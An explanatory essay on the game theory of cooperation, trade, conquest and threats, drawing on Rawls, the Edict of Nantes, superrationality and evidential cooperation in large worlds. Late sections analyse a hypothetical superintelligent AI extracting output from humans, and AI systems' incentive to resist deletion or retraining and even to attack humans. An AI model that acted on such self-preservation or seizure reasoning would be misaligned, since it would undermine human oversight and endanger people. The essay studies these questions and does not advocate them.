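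The budget example partly supports Rawls. If A's chance of holding power rises from 60 to 80 percent, A will stop respecting an equal split, however long the parties expect to deal with each other. But A doesn't abandon the bargain each time it wins an election, because it agreed to share knowing that it would sometimes win. Rawls's comparison with a treaty leaves out this difference between a change in A's chances and a single win. A democratic constitution sets out in advance how power will change hands, and a party that expects to win some elections and lose others can support it throughout. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski argued that losing parties accept defeat as long as they have a good enough chance of winning later.

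Barry Weingast added in 1997 that citizens must be willing to defend one another. A government can abuse one group if the others stand by, so it will hold back only if it expects them to resist together. Suppose a group loses 1 point by defending a rival, would lose 6 if its own rights were taken away, and can expect the rival to defend it next time in return. If the group has an even chance of being the next target, it should help when the chance of a next time is at least one third. If its chance of being the next target is below one sixth, it shouldn't help even if a next time is certain. Groups that feel safe therefore have little reason to protect others, which brings back Rawls's worry.

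Moral motives have a similar weakness. *When Public Reason Fails Us* points out that people with a sense of justice want to treat others fairly only if they are reasonably sure that others will do the same. A society full of such people could still end up treating each other unfairly if they doubted each other. An overlapping consensus therefore needs trust as well as shared principles, though its members are less tempted to cheat.

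Rawls thought a modus vivendi could grow into something better. People might accept toleration reluctantly, to end a civil war, and then see that it works. Most people's beliefs are loose enough for them to support toleration without deciding whether it follows from their religion. If they later notice a conflict between the two, they may adjust their religious views instead of giving up toleration. Trust grows over the generations as each side sees the other keep its word.

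### The Edict of Nantes

France tried such a truce in 1598, when Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes after nearly four decades of religious war. The edict let the Protestant minority, the Huguenots, worship in many of the places where they were already established. According to Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)*, they also received 150 places of refuge, including 51 strongholds with their own garrisons. Henry declared the edict permanent and irrevocable, but he granted the strongholds for eight years, after which the grant had to be renewed.

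Dees (1999) argues in *Establishing Toleration* that the peace depended more on trust in the king than on trust between the two religions. Henry had led the Huguenots before he became a Catholic, and both sides expected him to punish whoever broke the peace first. A Catholic fanatic murdered him in 1610. The Huguenots soon came to believe that the new government would let Catholics attack them, and that they would do better to strike first. Many joined a revolt by nobles in 1614, and a larger rebellion followed in the 1620s. The rebellion failed, and by 1629 the Huguenots had lost their garrisons.

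The edict lasted another 56 years, which suggests that the Huguenots' own strength was not all that had protected them. France was often at war abroad, and van der Linden (2022) explains in *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* that forcing the Huguenots to convert would have risked a second war at home. In his memoirs, Louis XIV described a policy of granting them nothing new and applying their existing rights as narrowly as he decently could. He made peace with the Dutch in 1678 and a truce with Spain and the Holy Roman Empire in 1684, then revoked the edict in October 1685.

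This sequence fits Rawls's account of a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. That balance also depended on the king's other enemies, so the Huguenots were safest when he was busy with them. Good behaviour did little to protect the Huguenots. They stayed out of the rebellions of 1648 to 1652, when the crown was weak, but Dees finds that few Catholics trusted them more as a result.

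The loss of balance is only part of the explanation. By 1685 Louis had found that quartering soldiers in Huguenot homes produced mass conversions, and he wanted to repair his reputation as a Catholic king. Van der Linden also describes research showing that both communities passed down stories of the other side's crimes in the civil wars. By the 1660s, people who had never seen those wars were demanding retribution for them. Contact over several generations had kept old grievances alive, whereas Rawls hoped it would build trust.

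Dees argues that France was not caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because the two sides did not prefer full mutual acceptance to a wary truce. Many Catholics and Huguenots believed they had a duty to bring the whole country to the true faith, and the truce let them keep hoping to win. Better guarantees could not have produced lasting toleration while they held that aim. But where the two groups were about equal in number, they often shared public offices and intermarried, so an even balance may have produced some of the acceptance that Rawls expected to develop over time.

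Louis was wrong about what he would gain. About 150,000 of France's 730,000 Protestants had fled by 1700. Van der Linden reports that historians now think the economic damage was limited, but the persecution helped William III, the Dutch leader who became king of England, assemble an alliance against France. The resulting war lasted nine years and ended in stalemate. Protestants who stayed kept worshipping in secret, and some fought a long revolt in the southern mountains. Louis no longer had to fear the Huguenots in government, but he had underestimated how foreign Protestants would respond.

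Dees gives several reasons why England's Act of Toleration of 1689 lasted, including royal support and a common fear of Catholic France. England also had many Protestant sects, so almost every group could expect to need tolerance from others. Voltaire thought that two religions would have cut each other's throats, but that thirty could live in peace. The act left out Catholics, against whom the Protestant groups had united, and Catholics did not gain full political rights until 1829.

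## Cooperation between agents who reason alike

The reasons to cooperate given so far depend on the rival later returning the favour, onlookers hearing about it, or power changing hands. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that some agents have a reason to cooperate even if nobody will ever repay them or learn what they did. He called this kind of reasoning superrationality in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983).

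*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) simplifies an example from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply C or D without talking to the others. Anyone who writes C earns $2 for each of the other 19 players, and anyone who writes D earns $5 for themselves. The players care only about their own money and will never play again. Writing D leaves a player $5 better off whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone writes C and only $5 if everyone writes D.

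Now suppose the players are exact copies of one person, sitting in identical rooms. Unless chance affects their decisions, they will all write the same letter. A player can therefore expect $38 from writing C and $5 from writing D, even though no player's reply influences anyone else's.

Hofstadter thought the players could reach the same answer without being copies of each other. If the problem has a right answer and all 20 players are good at reasoning, they will all find it, just as schoolchildren who can do long division all get the same result. A player also can't gain by making an exception for herself. If the Emacs club decides that everyone should cooperate except the Emacs club, it should expect the Vi club to use the same reasoning to exempt itself.

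### How alike the players must be

Let m be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, you can then expect mR + (1 − m)S if you cooperate and mP + (1 − m)T if you defect. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

m > (T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)].

At the fair, m has to be above 0.9, which means that the Emacs club's decision to organise must raise the chance that the Vi club organises by 80 percentage points, say from 10 to 90 percent. The threshold for reciprocity between these clubs was also 0.8. Between clubs that are indifferent to each other, an m of 0.75 is enough.

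With more players, a weaker link between their choices is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In the game with 20 players, a player who writes C gives up $5 and could gain $2 from each of the other 19. Writing C is worthwhile if it makes each of them at least about 13 percentage points more likely to write C too.

### Two theories of choice

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. The Emacs club's decision does not affect the Vi club's, so the Emacs club should use the same probability that the Vi club organises when evaluating each of its own options. Organising is then 10 points worse, whatever that probability is. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should compare how well she can expect things to go if she does each act. The probability that the Vi club organises can then be higher if the Emacs club organises than if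 it doesn't.

A causal decision theorist can agree that copies will choose alike and still defect. Learning that she had cooperated would be good news, since it would mean that her copies had too, but she doesn't think good news is a reason to act. The philosopher David Lewis called evidential reasoning an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) question this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They point out that someone who wants to know how well she would do by cooperating only needs to consider the possibilities in which she cooperates.

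Each side can cite cases in which the other's theory seems to give the wrong answer. Oesterheld discusses an example from Yudkowsky in which a gene causes people both to chew gum and to get fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of gum chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99 percent of non-chewers. Among people without it, 8 percent of chewers and 11 percent of non-chewers die. Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, but chewers die more often overall because most of them have the gene. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that people should give up gum, because chewing it is evidence of having the gene.

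Oesterheld replies that the gene presumably works by giving people a craving, so someone who decides by reading the study and calculating learns nothing about her genes from her decision. He adds that some decision theories count the link between two similar reasoners but ignore the link through a gene, so someone who follows them can chew gum and still cooperate with a copy of herself.

*ECL potential objections and FAQ* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) includes Arif Ahmed's case against causal decision theory. You choose between two bets on the statement that the past was such as to make you take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the statement is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better either way, and you can't change the past, so Ahmed thinks a causal decision theorist must take it. But everyone who takes Bet 1 loses a dollar, and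 everyone who takes Bet 2 wins one. A commenter answers that taking Bet 2 makes the statement true, so a causal decision theorist can also take Bet 2.

Philosophers haven't settled the dispute. Oesterheld cites a survey on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box according to its forecast of your choice. About 30 percent of philosophers gave the causal answer and 20 percent the evidential one, and specialists in decision theory leaned further towards the causal answer.

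The two theories agree in one case. If a causal decision theorist knows that someone will copy her tonight and make her play against the copies tomorrow, she should commit to cooperation before she is copied, because the copies will inherit the commitment. But this gives her no reason to cooperate with similar agents who already exist.

### Why the argument is weak between acquaintances

Oesterheld accepts superrationality but doubts that it matters much in dealings between people, because they rarely think enough alike and usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. When Hofstadter tried a version of the prisoner's dilemma on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected.

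Oesterheld shows how outside evidence undermines the argument for cooperating by adding a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly. The postal worker tells each player that 18 of the other 19 will write D. A player who believes him learns nothing more about the others from her own choice, so she should write D. She should also write D if he tells her that all the others will write C. The information is useful to each player, but they would all be better off if none of them had it.

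The Emacs club is in much the same position if it has watched the Vi club tend its own booth for years. A club's reason for cooperating also matters. If the Emacs club organises only because it believes in superrationality, its choice is no evidence of what a Vi club that rejects superrationality will do.

### Strangers in distant places

Our own choices could be better evidence about beings we can never observe than about those we can, because we know far less about them. Oesterheld's extension of the argument, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs three premises. The universe, or a collection of universes, must be big enough to contain very many agents. Some of them must reason about such choices as we do but want different things. They must also care about what happens in places they will never reach, because we cannot help a distant being who only wants to eat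 ice cream, but we may be able to help one who wants less suffering anywhere.

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it is left. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 point by her values, or help create a happy society with interesting art, which is worth 100 points to distant agents who value both. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of art and suffering, and could relieve a lot of that suffering without giving up much art. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the art lover will help too.

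In the simplest case, a large number of agents all make the same choice. Each can produce some benefit for her own values, or a benefit of size b for each of k other agents picked at random. If everyone helps, each agent can expect to be helped k times, and so to receive k × b. She should help whenever k × b is more than she could produce for her own values. Her own values get no priority, and the number of uncorrelated agents who defect makes no difference.

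Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should pursue the same compromise between their values, giving no extra weight to their own. He recommends promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure our successors, including AI systems, reason well about these questions. He sees less point in campaigning for one's own values, because distant agents who reason alike would then campaign for theirs.

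Unlike reciprocity, cooperation between agents who reason alike can require an agent to help someone who will never help her. Nguyen and Aldred suppose that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie. If each agent helps the one whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice helps Charlie, Charlie helps Bob, and Bob helps Alice. Alice's choice to help Charlie is then evidence that Bob will help her.

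### Weak links to very many agents

Distant agents are unlikely to be close copies of anyone here, but Oesterheld thinks their numbers make up for it. If one agent's decision to help raises the probability that each of a billion others will help by one percentage point, she can expect ten million more of them to help.

But some of those ten million share her values, and by helping others they neglect her aims. Suppose a billion agents share her values and a billion share the art lover's, and each can give up 1 point by their own values to produce 100 by the other group's. If her choice raises everyone's chance of helping by one percentage point, ten million more art lovers will produce a billion points for her values, while ten million more agents like her will give up ten million, so helping is clearly worthwhile. But if her choice is 200 times better as evidence about agents who share her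 values than about art lovers, only 50,000 more art lovers will help, and they will produce 5 million points, half of the ten million that agents like her give up.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, states this condition in general form. An agent gains if the help she expects from agents with other values outweighs the loss she expects from agents who share hers, each weighted by how common she thinks those agents are. He argues that the weights can also reflect how similarly each group reasons.

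In one of his examples, agents divide their resources between two aims, and an agent's progress on each aim grows with the square root of what she spends on it. The table gives figures for a simple version in which the two groups are in the same position.

| Chance that a distant agent has the other aim, as each agent sees it | Share each agent spends on the other aim | Gain compared with no cooperation |
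|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

The gain falls faster than the chance does, because agents give less and expect fewer others to give anything back. Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly when returns diminish faster, such as when value grows with the logarithm of spending.

### Agreeing on terms without talking

Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about how the players' choices are correlated, under which no player expects to do better by choosing differently. Joint cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium, and Treutlein proves that any Pareto improvement on an ordinary equilibrium can be one too. As with the folk theorem for repeated games, the result shows that cooperation is possible, but not which cooperative outcome to expect.

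Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three cake lovers who can send each other cake but can't talk. The first has a strawberry cake and a vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much. The second has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much. The third has a strawberry cake and likes both equally. They would all gain if the first ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would benefit them all, and each must send cake without knowing which division the others have in mind.

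Treutlein suggests the Nash solution as a natural choice, since similar reasoners might settle on the same simple rule. It isn't always stable, because a subgroup may do better with its own compromise. Two groups that cooperate can also leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

Distant agents will also have very different options, so it is unclear what counts as making the same choice. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for a joint policy that shares the gains fairly, which requires estimating how much influence the others think they have. Nguyen and Aldred hope that agents can all make the same abstract commitment to promote the combined values of everyone who makes it. They mention unpublished work according to which these differences are serious enough to make the whole idea irrelevant.

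### Do similar reasoners share values?

Jim Buhler argues in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* that the correlation between agents' choices is much more fragile than Oesterheld assumes. He wrote the essay in 2023 and posted it in 2025, warning that it may not reflect his current views. Two agents with the same decision theory may still choose differently if they have seen different evidence or process it differently. Even a change of mood could make their choices differ. A person's choices after lunch are more likely to match her own choices before lunch than those of a randomly chosen alien. So agents whose choices are correlated probably have a common origin, which tends to produce common values.

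If Buhler is right, the agents we correlate with either want roughly what we want, which leaves little to trade, or have values we can't predict. DiGiovanni (2025) also argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values.

Oesterheld had considered a similar worry and replied that agents with almost any values can use evidential decision theory. That doesn't answer Buhler, who thinks a shared decision theory isn't enough. But agents can still have reason to cooperate if the correlations differ somewhat. In the art lovers example, helping remains worthwhile until the correlation with like-minded agents is about 100 times stronger than the correlation with the others. Nobody knows how to measure the real ratio, and an agent would still have to guess what the others want.

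Some critics suspect that the argument just multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. Nguyen and Aldred reply with Oesterheld's example of a box of a million balls. If each ball has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Likewise, an agent with a small chance of being linked to each distant agent is almost certainly linked to many of them. The reply fails if the agent is linked either to nearly everyone or to nobody, as is roughly the case for someone who thinks causal decision theory is probably right.

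An infinite universe raises another problem. If infinitely many copies of you each gain $2, the total is no larger than if each gains $1, because both totals are infinite. Cooperating then seems no better than defecting. Nguyen and Aldred reply that infinities are a problem for everyone's ethics, and that several proposed ways of comparing infinite worlds do rank the $2 outcome higher. Treutlein avoids the problem by assuming a finite number of agents.

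Nguyen and Aldred report that Oesterheld estimates acting on the idea is worth as much to his values as multiplying his resources by 1.5 to 5. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of this research took place, says in its *Overview* of the subject that the idea isn't currently one of its research priorities.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Universes can specialize*, argues that the gains could be astronomical, because each universe could produce what it is best suited to produce. His proposal also relies on simulating distant agents to find out what they value and whether they cooperate. Nguyen and Aldred distinguish this kind of conditional bargain, known as acausal trade, from evidential cooperation, which needs only similar reasoning. One commenter repeats the causal objection that what we make here doesn't change what other universes do. Another can't see how he benefits from goods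 that nobody can send him. Stein-Perlman accepts that the argument works only for people who care what happens in other universes.

### Helping someone who would have helped you

In *Counterfactual trade*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) describes a different bargain. Suppose the Emacs club is rich and the Vi club is poor. The Emacs club can easily imagine a world where their positions are reversed, and the rich Vi club in that world would be imagining this one. The Emacs club helps the real Vi club, and in return the imagined Vi club helps the imagined Emacs club. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the golden rule could have arisen in this way. People may also feel they owe more to their neighbours than to strangers because it is easier to imagine trading places with a neighbour.

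A commenter asks what it would mean for an American slaveowner and his slave to swap places, since the society that made one of them a slave would have to be quite different. Cotton-Barratt replies that any world in which the slave had power over the owner would be enough, though people may be less inclined to trade with someone whose place they find hard to imagine.

Another commenter objects that people cannot trade with someone they have only imagined. Cotton-Barratt replies that the reversed world may exist in a large enough universe, and that an agent may care about the people in it. Imagining a reversal may also be a convenient rule that leaves real people better off when they all follow it.

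The first answer depends on the same large universe as Oesterheld's argument, and on similar reasoning to connect the two worlds. The second gives an agent a selfish reason to follow the rule only if doing so makes others more likely to follow it, through their gratitude, her reputation or their similarity to her. If an Emacs club is certain to stay rich and cares about no other world, it gains nothing from the fact that a rich Vi club would have been generous.

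## When the other side can take or threaten instead of trade

A group that is certain to stay stronger than its rival has little reason to fear retaliation or a change of government. In *Of Justice*, Hume imagined rational creatures who live among us but are so much weaker in body and mind that they can never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply to them. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

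Hume's creatures might be excellent weavers, but their usefulness wouldn't protect them, because we could take their cloth without paying. As *Hume on Resentment* points out, they can resent this treatment. But they have no way to make us worse off for it, so only our kindness would restrain us.

Hume thought people stand in this relation to animals. He wrote that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves equally far above American Indians, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity" towards them. He also observed that men in every country are strong enough to deny women property if they unite, but that women can usually break up the alliance. He was too optimistic, since English wives did not gain full control of their own property until 1882. But he was right that a strong group can dominate a weak one only while its own members stick together.

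Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* has a similar limit, because his constrained maximisers cooperate only where they expect to benefit. He accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual advantage. Critics such as Allen Buchanan and Martha Nussbaum consider this a reason to reject mutual advantage as an account of justice. Their objection doesn't show that the strong have a selfish reason to help people who can offer them nothing.

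Gauthier tried to protect weak people who have something to offer. In his fable, masters free their slaves to save the cost of overseers and chains, and the slaves promise in return to keep serving. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep the promise, because only force had made its terms acceptable. Gauthier concludes that a bargain should start from what each side would have without coercion. His argument gives masters a reason to offer better terms only if they want to stop paying for overseers.

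### Better than isolation, but not better than seizure

Even a very productive country can gain by trading with an unproductive one. A side has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other side does. Suppose two villages have 30 workers each. In a year, a worker in the strong village can produce 6 sacks of grain or 3 coats, and a worker in the weak village can produce 1 sack or 2 coats. The strong village is better at making both, but it gives up two sacks of grain for each coat it makes, while the weak village gives up only half a sack.

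Both villages want equal numbers of sacks and coats, so the table counts sets of one sack and one coat.

| Arrangement | Strong village | Weak village |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 60 | 20 |
| Weak village makes only coats and swaps 30 for 30 sacks | 70 | 30 |
| Strong village takes all but 10 sets, before the cost of using force | 90 | 10 |

Trade makes each village 10 sets better off than isolation. But the strong village would get 20 more than that by forcing the weavers to work and leaving them just enough to live on. Comparative advantage explains why specialisation raises the two villages' total from 80 sets to 100, whether the weavers are paid or forced, but it doesn't determine how the villages divide the gain.

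Trade is therefore better for the strong village only if using force loses it more than 20 sets a year. Some of that loss may come from people working badly under compulsion. But if guarding the weavers used no resources, they would have to make less than half as many coats under force as they do when free for trade to be better in this example.

The villages may still avoid violence, since Fearon's bargaining range exists here too. If the strong village would lose 5 sets a year by using force, it would end up with 85, and both villages would prefer a tribute that leaves the strong village with 87 and the weak village with 13. But the weak village can never keep more than its 10 sets for subsistence plus the number the strong village would lose by taking the rest.

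The weavers are in more danger if the strong village wants their land and has people to settle on it. Another 30 of its own workers would produce 60 sets there, for a total of 120. The strong village would then gain most by driving the weavers out.

### What the stronger side compares

Let t be what the stronger side gets each year from trade, s what it would get each year after a conquest, once it has paid its guards, and C the one-off cost of conquering. If δ is the chance that there will be another year, trade is better when

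(s − t)/(1 − δ) < C.

If guards cost 5 sets a year, s is 85 and t is 70. If conquest costs another 100 sets, the strong village should trade when δ is below 0.85 and conquer when it is above. A longer future makes fighting more attractive, as in Tingley's experiment, here because a conqueror keeps collecting from what he has seized. Patience favours trade only if s is lower than t, meaning that a conquered neighbour is worth less each year than a free one.

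Some valuable things are very hard to seize, such as the trading connections that Muslim merchants in medieval Indian ports had across the Indian Ocean. Their Hindu neighbours could neither copy nor steal these connections. In 2013 the economist Saumitra Jha reported that these former ports were about five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than comparable towns. By then Muslims had long since lost their dominance of overseas trade, so Jha attributes the difference to institutions that the two communities had built while they needed each other.

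Taking everything people produce can also remove their reason to produce it. If a population produces 100 × (1 − r) when its ruler takes a share r, the ruler collects the most by taking half. Thompson (2025) applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical superintelligent AI that wants as much as it can get from humans. If people can flee to a rival, competition limits how much the AI takes. If they can't flee but the AI expects to stay in control, it still has an interest in keeping them productive. If it has no long-term stake in them, they may be able to withhold future output unless the AI gives them something in return. People are worse off in each case than in the one before. In all three cases, people must be able to produce something the AI wants.

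Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that robbing one group can frighten everyone else. The other American states could easily defeat Alaska, but they don't seize its wealth, mainly, he thinks, because total expropriation would undermine trust in property everywhere. His historical example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and abolished private trade, and the economy was devastated.

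But War Communism threatened almost every owner, so it doesn't show what happens when a government robs only one group. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) has a better example for Assadi, quoting a historian on the Portuguese Inquisition. The Inquisition seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent, and foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants generally, because they couldn't recover a loan from a debtor in prison. However, the United States took Native American land for more than a century while its settlers felt secure in their own property and its economy grew. A seizure alarms bystanders only if they think it could happen to them or to someone who owes them money.

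### Why a poor rival can be expensive to fight

The villages example assumes that the weak side can't fight back effectively. In 1991 the economist Jack Hirshleifer published a model in which both sides can arm. Each divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and each side's share of the pot equals its share of the total fighting effort.

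The table shows results for the simplest version of his model, in which each unit of resources produces one unit of output and the two sides have 100 units between them.

| Resources (rich side, poor side) | Spent on fighting | Output | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 25, 25 | 50 | 25, 25 |
| 80, 20 | 24.7, 20 | 55.3 | 30.6, 24.7 |
| 90, 10 | 21.6, 10 | 68.4 | 46.8, 21.6 |

A side with less than half its rival's resources can end up with the same income, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. The richer side produces most of the output they fight over, so the poorer side has more to gain from capturing output than from adding to it.

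When one side has 70 units of resources and the other has 30, both would rather keep what they have than fight. But a side that starts with 10 units would get 21.6 by fighting, so it would reject a peace that left it with only 10. Its rival would end up with 46.8 after a fight, so it could offer the poorer side 30 of the 100 units and be much better off with the remaining 70. A rich group can therefore have a strong instrumental reason to be generous to a poor group it dislikes.

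This result depends on how decisive superior force is. If each side's share depends on the cube of its fighting effort, a side with 30 units spends all of them on fighting and gets only 12, while its rival gets 21.5. In Hirshleifer's model, both sides also have the same fighting ability per unit of resources, and neither can permanently disarm the other. So the model applies to a poor group with weapons, but not to Hume's creatures.

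In a related model from 1992, Stergios Skaperdas found that two sides may live in peace without property rights if arming does little to improve their chances of winning. He also found peaceful outcomes in which one side dominates the other. Other things being equal, the side whose resources are more productive has less power, because it gives up more by turning them into weapons.

### The dispute over legal rights for AI systems

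Salib and Goldstein apply similar reasoning to AI systems that roughly match human abilities but want different things. The law treats such systems as property that an owner may delete or retrain, which gives them a reason to resist. In their model, each side gets 3,000 points if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Giving the AI a right not to be deleted may not end this prisoner's dilemma, because the right takes from humans whatever it gives to the AI, and a transfer large enough to satisfy the AI may be too large for humans to accept. Salib and Goldstein instead propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power for a vaccine, though not a promise by either side not to destroy the other. If each exchange earns both sides 3 points, trade is worth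 more than a lone attack after 1,667 exchanges.

That calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange has a probability δ of being followed by another, trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. The winner of a war might also go on producing with what it had seized. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more, so each side must also expect the other to keep the peace. They also admit that comparative advantage may not protect humans. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines, just as a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 for a tax return she could do herself in half an hour. But an AI short of energy would do better to take the energy that people need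 to live.

Critics worry about what happens as AI systems grow stronger. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, called AI rights a "huge mistake" because they would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down." *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances one party's rights against another's, and could allow a shutdown after due process. A response to *Beyond Control*, an essay in favour of such rights, objects that AI systems might grow rich enough to ignore humanity. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says his own case does not rely on AI systems wanting to employ people. Salib and Goldstein suggest letting AI systems keep the rights only if they do not use their wealth to become more dangerous. But this runs into Fearon's commitment problem again, because humans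 could enforce that condition only while they were strong enough to take the rights away.

### Offers and threats

A party that can't take what it wants may still get it by threatening to do something its rival hates. Victoria, the vegetarian in Ord's example, gains 10 points if Paul gives up meat and loses 3 by making the donation he wants. Suppose Paul will keep eating meat either way, but threatens to buy the same amount again and throw it away unless she donates. If he did this, he would lose 1 point and she would lose 10.

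| Outcome | Victoria | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| No deal and no threat | 0 | 0 |
| She donates and he gives up meat | 7 | 6 |
| She donates and he eats meat as usual | −3 | 8 |
| She refuses and he carries out the threat | −10 | −1 |

Victoria donates in both the trade and the threat because the alternative is worse, but the disagreement point differs. If she refuses Paul's offer to give up meat, she is no worse off than if they had never met. When he threatens her, refusing leaves her at −10, and even donating leaves her below zero.

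Paul does better by threatening Victoria than by trading with her, provided she gives in. He can threaten her at little loss to himself because she cares much more about animals than he does, which also made their trade worthwhile. So an agent with unusual values has many opportunities to trade but is also easy to threaten.

In 1953 Nash extended his theory of bargaining to cover threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and then they bargain. If they can make payments worth the same to both, each side's payoff is half the total available plus half the difference between its own disagreement payoff and the other's. A threat that would lower Paul's disagreement payoff by 1 point and Victoria's by 10 therefore raises his payoff from the settlement by 4.5 points and lowers hers by the same amount. In Nash's theory the parties always settle, so threats change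 the terms but nobody carries them out.

In practice, it is often hard to tell a threat from an offer. Ord notes that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He could then present his demand as an ordinary moral trade. To detect this, the people he asks to pay would have to know what he would have eaten if nobody had been willing to pay, which is the problem of counterfactual trust.

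In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a harder case, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every day offers to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. An agent concerned only with its own aims can set aside the moral question and ask whether doing the favour will encourage more beatings. Salib and Goldstein similarly warn that people's contract offers to AI systems would resemble threats if people could destroy those systems without paying damages.

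Ord doubts that perverse incentives could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers once they believed the offers did more harm than good. That is plausible for a single large buyer. But if a thousand vegetarians each pay one meat-eater to give up meat, each saves some animals and bears only a small part of the harm from encouraging others to demand payment. They may all keep paying even when they would be better off if none of them did.

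### Making a threat believable

Victoria has reason to doubt Paul's threat, because if she refuses, carrying it out would lose him a point and gain him nothing. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a threat works only if the other side believes the threatener will carry it out, even though he would then rather not. The threatener can make it believable by giving up his freedom to back down. For example, Paul might pay a butcher in advance to deliver the meat unless Victoria's receipt arrives by Friday.

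Schelling also noted that people have to give something up to keep a promise that succeeds or carry out a threat that fails. Someone whose threat works gives up almost nothing, so one person can threaten many others as long as most of them pay. If Victoria pays, Paul gains 8 points, and if she refuses, he loses 1. The threat is therefore worth making if he thinks her chance of paying is greater than one in nine.

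The target can also commit herself. Schelling pointed out that someone who can't pay, or can't receive the message, is hard to threaten. Victoria could put her money in a trust that forbids such payments, but this protects her only if Paul knows about it before he commits. If he instructs the butcher on the same day she signs the trust deed, the butcher delivers the meat and both lose.

### The cost of refusing to pay

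A firm policy of refusing removes the reason to make threats, but Victoria loses more if Paul makes one anyway and carries it out. She then loses 10 points, compared with 3 if she pays. If Paul carries out every threat, refusing is better for her only if it prevents more than 70 percent of the threats she would otherwise face. If half of the threats are bluffs, that threshold falls to 40 percent. The policy must also be well known, because Paul will still threaten her if he thinks she is only 85 percent likely to refuse.

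Studies disagree about how much refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnapping. In 2016 Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated that successful negotiations by terrorist kidnappers encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries. But a 2017 report by the think tank New America found that citizens of countries that paid ransoms were not kidnapped at disproportionately high rates. It also found that jihadist groups freed 81 percent of hostages from continental Europe, where several governments were thought to pay, but only 25 percent of American hostages.

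The two findings are compatible if kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can find. Ransoms would then make kidnapping more profitable and put every foreigner at greater risk, while a single country's refusal to pay would do little to protect its own citizens. A policy of refusal works best when threateners know in advance who pays and choose their targets accordingly.

People may also refuse because they resent being exploited, as many did against extortionate strategies in repeated games. This resentment can help someone who wants a reputation for refusing. But it deters only those who can recognise it, just as a constrained maximiser's honesty helps only with those who can recognise it.

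### When threats consume the gains from trade

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that threats could undo much of the benefit they expect from bargaining between groups with different values. Suppose trade would raise the value of the future from 50 to 90 by one group's standards. If other groups then spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats against it, and each unit spent this way does 40 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good, the group loses the whole gain.

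The harm could be this disproportionate partly because many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Some views also limit how good the future can be but not how bad. And some bad things may take fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. Even if no threats were carried out, a group could lose heavily by repeatedly giving up resources to prevent them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to make threats, and so would lose resources to those with fewer scruples.

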